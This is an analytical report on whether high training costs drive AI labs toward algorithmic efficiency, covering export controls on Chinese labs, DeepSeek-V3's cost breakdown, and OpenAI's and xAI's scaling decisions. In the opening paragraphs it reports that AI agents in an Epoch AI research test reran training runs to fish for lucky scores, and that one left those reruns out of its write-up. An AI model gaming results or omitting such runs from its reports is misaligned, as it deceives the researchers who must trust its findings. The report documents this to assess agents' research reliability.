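*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October 2026, describes a test that requires more originality. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours, worth several thousand dollars, to develop a new post-training technique. Epoch compared their results with a recent technique by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper describing that technique or had internet access.

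GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and the figure was 15% when adjusted for time. It seems to have achieved this by copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. Human researchers therefore have to check every result, which offsets some of the labor the agents save.

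The same test would not work for newer models, because their training data probably included the human researchers' paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published technique, but it did not match the original result, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult. One technique is a narrow basis for judging agents in general, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

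Fable 5's results in the two tests probably differ so much because the tasks differ. In the speedrun, an agent can try a small change, get a clear score and try again. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more general pattern in which agents make progress where success is easy to verify but can't yet manage open-ended research. On this evidence, agents will first cut the cost of refining known methods in small models. A laboratory must still pay for the same large experiments to confirm that a refinement also helps in a frontier run.

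## What laboratories short of chips have done

American export controls on China come closest to the kind of outside event that Whitfill recommends studying, because they limit computing power at some laboratories but not others.

### The controls

In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed that it could no longer sell its A100 and H100 chips to mainland China, according to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025). The US Commerce Department's general rules followed in October. Nvidia then made the H800 for the Chinese market. It has the same peak speed as the H100, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H800's links to other chips in the same server carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

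The United States banned the H800 too in October 2023. It tightened the rules again in December 2024 (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025) and restricted the H20, another weakened chip, in April 2025. The latest rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for Chinese companies that want large amounts of computing from advanced American chips in overseas data centers (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

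These controls ration chips rather than raise their price. An American laboratory can choose to pay a $1 billion training bill, but a Chinese laboratory with the same money may find no legal seller. In the budget model described earlier, rationing only the chips for the final run frees money for research, but rationing all chips cuts research too. Smuggling and overseas rental let companies get more chips by paying more, so the controls act partly like a price increase. Even so, the Chinese case is mainly evidence about shortage, and weaker evidence about high training bills.

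### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) accounts for its cost as follows:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

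The $2 is an assumed rental price, since DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 chips. The total excludes salaries, the purchase of the cluster, earlier research, and "ablation experiments", in which researchers retrain a model without one component to see what that component contributes. Post-training also used answers from one of DeepSeek's own reasoning models, and the table doesn't include the cost of training that model.

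Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, put V3's training at about 250 billion operations per token, which makes 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the whole of pretraining. Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is 39% of the H800's 16-bit peak, an ordinary rate for a large run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 2,448 billion operations per token and about ten times as much compute in total, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same $2 an hour and 40% utilization, it would have cost about $53 million. (The $57 million given earlier rests on a more detailed count of operations.)

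Nearly all of the tenfold cost difference between the two models therefore comes from the number of operations. DeepSeek's chips were not unusually cheap on this accounting and did not perform unusually many operations per hour.

### How the savings work

**Mixture of experts saves FLOP.** An ordinary "dense" network uses every parameter to process every token. In most of its layers, V3 replaces the largest component with many small networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, plus one expert that handles every token. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters. The method does not save memory, because the chips still have to hold all 671 billion.

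A mixture-of-experts model works well only if its experts get similar amounts of work, since otherwise some chips wait for others. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable number to each expert's score, lowering the number when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused. This number affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight their outputs get.

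**Multi-head latent attention saves memory.** When a language model writes, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token so that it does not have to recalculate them. V3 uses multi-head latent attention to compress them into one short list of numbers per token. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52. This helps most when people use the finished model, but it also helps in reinforcement learning, where the model generates a lot of text.

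**8-bit arithmetic makes each operation faster.** It can in theory double the speed of 16-bit arithmetic, and it halves the memory needed for the numbers stored in 8 bits. The number of operations stays the same, so it is not a gain in algorithmic efficiency as defined here.

An 8-bit format covers a narrow range, so one very large number can spoil the precision of all the others that share its scale. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale. The H800 also adds up 8-bit products imprecisely, with errors of up to nearly 2% in one test, so DeepSeek moved the partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 terms. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

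**Overlapping communication with computation saves time.** V3's experts sit on different servers, so tokens have to be sent to them and back. DeepSeek found that this took about as long as the computing. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, processes one batch of tokens while another is in transit. If a step takes one second of computing and one second of communication, overlapping them completely cuts it from two seconds to one.

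DualPipe mainly hides traffic between servers, which runs on slower links that developers with H100s use too. The H800's weakness is in the links within a server, and two of DeepSeek's other choices address it more directly. DeepSeek saved enough memory to avoid tensor parallelism, which splits single calculations among several chips and needs very fast links between them. It also sent each token to at most four servers, so a token crosses the slow network once per server and then reaches its experts over the faster internal links.

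The methods suited to the H800, a weakened chip, helped it reach a normal training speed. Most of the advantage over Llama came from mixture of experts, which would have saved operations on any chip.

### Whether the shortage forced the inventions

Several writers credit export controls with making Chinese AI developers more efficient. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a case study of the Chinese company Tencent, argues that better software let Chinese laboratories train leading models on permitted chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) holds that hardware constraints forced Chinese developers to work more efficiently.

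DeepSeek's own statements partly support this. Zhao and colleagues write that each design decision was "carefully aligned with hardware constraints". This shows that the H800 shaped DeepSeek's solutions, but DeepSeek might have worked just as hard on efficiency without the controls, since engineers with H100s also design around the chips they have. In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues give cost as a motive. They describe the "exorbitant costs" of the largest clusters as a barrier to smaller teams, and present DeepSeek's methods as a way past it.

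#### Dates

All the main methods build on work from before the controls:

| Method | Earlier work | DeepSeek's addition |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 2017 and 2021 | smaller experts and a new way to balance them, 2024 |
| Latent attention | sharing keys and values, 2019 | compressing them together, 2024 |
| 8-bit training | low-precision training, 2017 to 2022 | use in a very large model, 2024 |
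| Overlap | two-way scheduling, 2021 | DualPipe, 2024 |

The basic methods predate the chip shortage, so the shortage did not produce them. The dates are weak evidence about whether it led to DeepSeek's additions, because DeepSeek started in 2023, after the controls began, and could not have invented anything before them.

*A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, that its developers built in about four months on a fixed compute budget. Like DeepSeek, they chose mixture of experts and latent attention. An ordinary budget limit was therefore enough for a laboratory to adopt these methods, although by then it could copy them from DeepSeek.

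#### The existing trend

Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly what the trend predicted. If costs fall about fourfold a year, a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should cost a third to a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two in compute, so it would be "on trend" if it cost about an eighth as much.

The size of the saving depends on which model V3 is compared with. V3's $5.6 million is about a fifth of the estimated $30 million for GPT-4o and about a tenth of the $53 million for Llama 3.1 405B, so Amodei's figure of an eightfold saving lies between the two. But Llama came out only five months before V3. At the rate of 2.7-fold a year that Ho and colleagues measured up to 2023, efficiency would have improved only 1.5-fold in that time.

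The comparison with Llama overstates V3's efficiency gain because Meta chose a dense design. V3 used 5.7 times less compute than GPT-4, which was released 21 months earlier, and the same trend predicts a factor of 5.9 over that period. Since V3 is a better model than the original GPT-4, its true gain was larger than 5.7. V3 was probably somewhat ahead of the average trend, but not by the factor of ten that the comparison with Llama suggests. Epoch AI similarly called it impressive but not highly unusual.

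#### How short of chips DeepSeek was

Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. He guesses that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had, and concludes that export controls were not the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations. If the reports are right, V3 was trained on 4% of DeepSeek's chips, and all of them together could have done the same number of chip-hours in a little over two days.

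Amodei says he cannot be certain of the figure, and he was arguing for stricter controls. The fleet also reportedly included H20s, which are less suited to training. But a quarter of that number would still be six times the size of the cluster that trained V3. A chip shortage may have limited DeepSeek's experiments and plans, but it is unlikely to have determined the size of the V3 run.

#### Learning from the leaders

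A follower can skip many experiments because it knows which ideas worked. Denain and Wu say it can learn this from papers, rumors and studying a rival's model, among other ways. A follower can also distill a leading model by training on its answers. Denain and Wu cite a claim by Anthropic, which makes Claude, that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models.

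Such help lowers the follower's training costs without the follower inventing anything. It could explain part of V3's performance, but not its low number of operations per token, which follows from the published design. Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had used American models in this way.

The best evidence that distillation matters comes from late 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had made it harder. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of the new safeguards. Anonymous accounts of one delay are limited evidence, but the safeguards would not have delayed a laboratory whose low costs came only from its own algorithms.

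### Chinese models in 2026

Chinese laboratories' models have kept growing, which suggests that the scarcity of chips has not turned the laboratories away from scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the simple rule for training compute, that is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. The paper gives no cost in dollars, but at V3's training speed and the same rent of $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining would have cost about $16 million.

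DeepSeek roughly doubled its training compute each year, while compute for frontier language models grew about fivefold a year. It also kept improving its methods and adopted Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun.

A smaller version, V4-Flash, gives some idea of how much more efficient training has become. It beats V3.2, a model of V3's size, on most of DeepSeek's tests, and its training compute, estimated by the simple rule, was about a quarter less than V3's. But most of the efficiency gains DeepSeek reports are in running the models. With a million tokens of text, the large V4 needs 27% as many operations as V3.2 for each new token and 10% as much memory for keys and values.

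An October update continued in this direction. Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), a repost of an investment note, reports that V4.1-Flash stores about 890 bytes per token, roughly an eightieth of V3's 70 kilobytes. The cost of a typical agent task fell from 3.3 yuan to 1.3. These savings matter a great deal to a company with few chips for serving customers, but they don't show that training became cheaper.

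Moonshot moved further toward scale with Kimi K3, which launched in July 2026 and has 2.8 trillion parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found from the published design that 69 of the model's 93 layers use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing each token with all of them. The other 24 use a version of DeepSeek's latent attention. Moonshot had also scaled up Muon, though *Dion3* (2026) attributes that success partly to a lucky fit with the company's model design and software.

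K3 was very close to the frontier at release. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that it came second to Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work, and that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price it as a discount substitute. Without a figure for K3's training compute, we can't tell from its performance whether Moonshot's methods were more efficient or its run was larger.

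#### Whether they bought more computing when they could

A White House official accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and using more of them in Thailand, probably for training (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026)). The official also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model, but Moonshot denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation (China Money Network, *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026)).

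Technical evidence followed in November, when Unemployment Labs released *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an analysis of published model weights. A model's parameters start from random values, and the exact numbers depend on the type of chip that generates them. The analysis recovered traces of those values. In six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026, the traces matched Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB300. The companies' earlier models matched the H100's generation. The match shows which chips generated the starting values, which suggests but does not prove that the same chips did the training.

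Moonshot was also willing to pay for access to more chips. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot gave up an agreement for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center after the United States announced its November rule. The deal was worth more than MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year, and 27 times the quoted cost of V3. Moonshot would have had less reason to sign it if it had found algorithms that could replace the chips.

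One response to the chip shortage has been to find other chips, which need not make algorithms more efficient. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority, and expected deliveries from Huawei as early as the fourth quarter of 2026 (The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*). Huxiu reports that DeepSeek calls the plan its biggest gamble, because keeping ten thousand of these chips working together is much harder than using one. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the tighter controls to add to the incentive for Chinese chips.

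#### The gap to the frontier

Amodei estimated that DeepSeek's V3 was seven to ten months behind the American models. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 was about three to six months behind in reasoning, and K3 was closer. Chinese developers apparently gained access to Blackwell chips while the gap narrowed, so working without those chips can't explain the improvement.

The November rule may reverse it. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months, and *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

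Z.ai's latest release seems to fit the popular account better. On November 23, with GLM-5.5 delayed, the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. But a smaller model does not necessarily take less compute to train, and the design must predate the rule, which had been in force for only four days. Z.ai also still plans to release GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters.

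### What a valid comparison would need

Two statistical studies address the question indirectly. Besides counting papers on efficiency, Jin and colleagues tracked how often developers copied open language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to work on them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest around the chip controls. This is evidence that the controls drew Chinese developers toward open models, but copying a project does not make training more efficient.

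*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, which found that those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. Chip companies are a poor guide to AI developers, because controls on foreign chips can give a Chinese chipmaker a larger market for its inventions, while an AI developer in the same country loses a source of chips.

A proper test would compare changes in efficiency between developers with and without restricted access:

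effect of the controls = (change among restricted developers) − (change among similar unrestricted developers)

If annual efficiency growth sped up from 2.5-fold to 4-fold among Chinese developers after the export controls, but also from 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold elsewhere, most of the Chinese speedup would have happened without the controls. Developers of similar size that can buy any chip, such as France's Mistral or the Korean team behind A.X K1, are a better comparison than OpenAI, which has a much larger budget. Efficiency should be measured by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, with distilled models counted separately.

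DeepSeek and Moonshot have no record from before the controls, so neither can be compared before and after them. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so unrestricted developers can adopt them, which hides part of any effect of the controls. DeepSeek became famous because V3 succeeded, so a fair sample would also have to include Chinese laboratories that faced the same shortage and fell behind.

The November 2026 rule offers a better test, because it affects companies that rent computing abroad more than Chinese companies that rely on chips at home. Researchers could compare the two groups before and after the rule, but they would have to separate its effect from that of American safeguards against distillation, which were tightening at about the same time.

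## What the richest laboratories have chosen

Unlike their Chinese rivals, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have had the money for both larger training runs and research into cheaper methods. Their choices are therefore the most direct evidence on the diversion claim, which holds that high costs move money away from larger runs. For about a year from late 2024, their choices seemed to support it.

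### The doubts of late 2024

Employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told reporters at that time that their next models were falling short of expectations, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary of the press coverage. OpenAI's new model, Orion, matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini disappointed its developers despite more data and computing power. Anthropic postponed Claude 3.5 Opus, which was not as good as the company expected given its size and cost. All three shifted focus from pretraining to post-training and to letting models work longer on each answer.

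The employees complained about the results of the larger runs, not their cost. Part of the problem was a lack of good new text. OpenAI tried synthetic data, but it made Orion too similar to earlier models. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* suggested that rising costs could lead companies to reallocate their training budgets, but this was its own forecast, not one it attributed to the employees.

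The heads of the laboratories disagreed about how serious the problem was. Sam Altman said "There is no wall", and Dario Amodei saw no evidence of leveling off, though both ran companies that needed investors to pay for larger clusters. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to lead a smaller laboratory, said the age of scaling was over.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, reports that many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told the site that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, and that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

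Yet the extra pretraining seems to have worked about as well as scaling laws predict. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* compares eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, so better algorithms probably explain little of the difference in their scores, which shows roughly what more compute alone achieves. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and it improved by at least as much as the Llama trend suggests. A trend from one company's models may not fit another's, but the result supports tmychow's explanation that researchers had found much cheaper ways to improve a model.

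### Why GPT-5 used less compute

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first main model in the series to use less training compute than its predecessor. Earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before.

The main reason it gives is the higher return on post-training. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, or $200 million and $2 million in the essay's example. Then researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models, and tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pretraining. In the example, tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million, compared with $400 million for pretraining.

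With the new techniques, a developer could also get the same performance from about a tenth of the pretraining. That would cut the cost of the final run from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

This was a move away from scaling up pretraining, but high prices did not cause it. If computing had cost a tenth as much, the two options would have cost $400,000 and $40 million. Post-training would still have been 100 times cheaper, so a laboratory would have made the same choice.

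OpenAI could also have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the experimental compute and perhaps the training data. Larger models take longer to work through the practice tasks used in post-training, so each experiment is slower and more expensive. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had been expecting GPT-5 since November 2023. Epoch AI is inferring this from outside OpenAI, but its explanation fits the order of events.

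Serving cost may have mattered too. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists OpenAI's prices for the model as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Prices include a profit margin, so they only roughly indicate what each model cost to run. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight OpenAI gave to serving cost, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a cheaper one.

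Transformer also describes a physical limit, the number of chips available. OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, by You's estimate. Another hundredfold increase in compute would have meant a pretraining run of about 10²⁷ FLOP, which needed at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. OpenAI would have had to use around half its chips for three months, which You said "would be pretty irresponsible", because it also needed them for customers and experiments. GPT-4.5 had already been too large for any single cluster available to OpenAI, so it was trained across several.

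At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion. OpenAI's research spending with Microsoft alone was more than seven times that in 2025, so it probably had the money but not the spare chips. When a company can't quickly get more chips, the real cost of a run is the value of the other work those chips could have done, which may be much higher than their rent. In that sense, cost did limit scale, but it came from a temporary shortage, and buying more chips would reduce it.

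### Grok 4

xAI chose the larger run. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any known model when it came out in July 2025. Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, which had used roughly a fifth as much compute.

Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked the algorithmic improvements that other laboratories had paid for. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result, and added, "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy."

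Lohn describes almost the opposite of the diversion claim. A company with enough money and chips may find it easier to pay for a huge, very expensive run than to invent a better method. xAI paid for such a run and got a model about as good as its rivals' best, about a month before GPT-5 came out.

The comparison covers only one pair of models, and it does not isolate pretraining, because xAI also trained Grok 4 with a great deal of reinforcement learning. But it gives little support to the idea that a training cost of several hundred million dollars forces a company to economize.

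### Pretraining, post-training and computing at use

Lohn describes a three-way trade-off between spending on pretraining, post-training and inference. A developer pays for training once per model but for inference with every answer. Reasoning models often give better answers if they write out more intermediate steps first, so a developer can also improve performance by spending more on each answer.

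Whether extra pretraining or longer reasoning is the better choice depends on how much people will use the model. Suppose a developer can get the same improvement from an extra $180 million of pretraining or from longer reasoning that adds one cent to the cost of each answer. Longer reasoning is cheaper if the model gives fewer than 18 billion answers in its lifetime. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says ChatGPT has about a billion users. A service of that size would reach 18 billion answers after 18 per user, and beyond that the extra pretraining would be cheaper.

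Heavy use also affects the best size for a model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and serving takes about two. Suppose a model with half as many parameters can perform equally well if it trains on four times as much text:

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 50 billion |
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
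| Compute to serve 100 trillion tokens | 20 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Total | 26 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 22 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The smaller model takes twice as much compute to train but less in total once serving is included. A developer may therefore choose less efficient training to save on serving, so a small model is not good evidence that the developer was trying to cut training costs.

A laboratory can use more compute overall even if its final training run is smaller. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because the company's spending on R&D compute was growing so quickly. It is also unclear what counts as part of a run. If a large model generates training text for a smaller one, the smaller model's training compute arguably includes some of the compute used to train the larger one.

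Laboratories run some of the experiments because final runs are so expensive. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that a laboratory wants to be sure it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before it commits to a large run (Transformer). His account directly supports the effort claim, that high cost raises the work put into efficiency, but he described this research as preparation for a large run, not a substitute for one.

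The cheap gains from post-training could not last long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million post-training run in its illustration would grow to $20 million after four months and $200 million after eight. Tripling it again would then cost as much as tripling the original pretraining run. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, similarly argued that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up" (Transformer).

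### The return to scale

Epoch AI correctly predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it was the company's largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). An OpenAI research vice president said the company had used these chips for pretraining (吕, 2026, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*).

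Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any model in its database, according to Our World in Data. That is nearly twice the figure for Grok 4. The estimate is consistent with what OpenAI has disclosed. Nvidia's Blackwell chips peak at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilization would take about 109 days to do that much computation.

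On H100s at $2 an hour, the same number of operations would cost about $1.3 billion. Blackwell chips are faster but rent for more, so this is only a rough guide to what OpenAI paid.

The other leading models of 2026 are harder to rank by training compute. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. The seven models with the highest estimates come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, so any estimate for Anthropic's Claude Fable or Claude Mythos is lower than those seven. Any estimate for Google's Gemini 4 or xAI's Grok 5 is lower than GPT-6 Astra's, but a model without an estimate could have used more compute than Astra.

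The pause was brief, as OpenAI followed GPT-4.5 with a larger model within 19 months, and Grok 4 set a new industry record only five months after GPT-4.5. But growth slowed to about threefold a year. GPT-6 Astra used about 45 times as much compute as GPT-4 had three and a half years earlier. At the fivefold annual rate typical of frontier language models since 2020, the increase would have been more than 250-fold.

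Growth in training compute slowed more among the best models than among the largest. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. Some larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform them.

GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, compared with 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable still leads on software engineering. The four-point gain over GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't measure the benefit of scale alone, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also credits advances in reinforcement learning and alignment.

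The larger training run may have reduced the work needed to use the model. In OpenAI's simulations of computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher. 吕 reports that GPT-6 Astra often needs less written-out reasoning. That would fit a shift from spending on each answer back to spending on training, although a shorter answer from a larger model does not necessarily take less compute.

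OpenAI intends to keep scaling. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying there are plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next. If OpenAI used all of them for a training run as long as GPT-6 Astra's, it could use about four times as much compute.

### What the companies have committed to spend

Anthropic has described its spending as more cautious than its rivals'. Dario Amodei said in a February 2026 interview that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company (Fortune, 2026). He expected extremely capable AI soon but was less sure when it would earn enough to pay for the computing.

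By November, Anthropic nonetheless had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to a prospectus amendment cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of this, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030. The $70.7 billion due in the 12 months from October 2026 is nearly twice Anthropic's annualized third-quarter compute expense.

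Earlier accounts of the prospectus give lower totals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, while Forlini reports plans to spend up to $567 billion. The figures probably cover different sets of obligations, so the differences don't show how fast the commitments grew.

OpenAI has also raised its planned spending. In February it gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute by 2030, while a July presentation allows $856 billion for computing and infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Part of the increase may come from a broader definition, since the February figure covered only "compute".

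These plans contradict a strong version of the diversion claim, in which high costs lead companies to stop expanding. They don't show how much of the computing will go to training, because the same data centers also serve customers and run experiments.

Fixed commitments also make a company's incentive to save computing power depend more on customer demand than on the size of its bill. Suppose a company must pay for a million chips whether or not it uses them. If customers need only 500,000, the company can use the rest for a huge training run at little extra cost, and an efficient training method saves it almost no money. If customers need 900,000, only 100,000 chips are left for research and training, and the same method becomes very valuable.

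Demand is also the main financial risk. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, so a fall in demand would put heavy pressure on its profit margins.

The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 makes these plans harder to finance. In its July presentation, OpenAI expected that between 2026 and 2030 it would spend $278 billion more cash than it took in, and Stan notes that partners finance much of the construction on top of that. When investors value a company less, it has to sell a larger share of itself to raise the same amount. Raising $100 billion gives new investors about 9% of a company valued at $1 trillion before the investment, but 12.5% of one valued at $700 billion.

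Anthropic is less exposed in the short run. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, so it could pay the next 12 months' obligations without raising more money. Over the longer term, both companies depend on rapid revenue growth or new investment.

A shortage of financing would test the diversion claim better than rising bills have. In the simple budget model, a smaller budget reduces efficiency research and training in the same proportion, so it would be evidence for diversion if a laboratory cut its final runs but protected its efficiency research.

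### Other reasons to save compute

A laboratory may work on efficiency for reasons other than the cost of training. Each reason would lead to somewhat different behavior:

| Reason | What a laboratory would do if this mattered most |
|---|---|
| Training cost | Reduce training operations even for models that few people will use |
| Serving cost | Train small models on more text than would minimize training cost |
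| Speed for users | Shorten the wait for an answer, even if that takes more computing |
| Shortage of chips | Limit projects it could pay for, and expand them when new chips arrive |
| Competition | Choose whatever gets a good model out soonest, even a wasteful run |

A shortage of chips explains OpenAI's choices better than the cost of training does. Brockman told Stratechery that the company was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to focus, and gave the cancellation of its video generator Sora as an example. OpenAI still trained its largest model so far once the chips at its Texas site became available, which it would have had little reason to do if it found large runs too expensive.

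That sequence does not rule out the other explanation for the pause, because the cheap gains from post-training were probably running out at about the same time. Both explanations predict a larger run in 2026. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what OpenAI expected from post-training and pretraining when it planned GPT-6 Astra.

Competition could have pushed the two companies in opposite directions, giving OpenAI a reason to release a smaller GPT-5 quickly and xAI a reason to spend heavily to reach the frontier. Serving cost is a plausible motive for GPT-5's size, but prices alone are not enough to tell how much it influenced the decision.

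The most useful evidence would be a laboratory's internal record of how it divides chip-hours between research on reducing training compute and research on reducing the compute needed to serve users. If training cost is the main motive, the share going to training efficiency should rise when the laboratory plans a larger run, even if it expects the same number of users. If serving cost matters more, the share going to serving efficiency should rise with the number of users, even if the next run is no larger.

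Changes in chip rental prices offer another test of whether training cost drives efficiency research. Anthropic rents much of its computing at short notice, while Google trains on its own chips. If cost does drive this research, a rise in rents should lead Anthropic to increase the share of its research devoted to saving training compute by more than Google does. Researchers would have to make the comparison when Anthropic could rent as many chips as it wanted, because a shortage could have the same effect.
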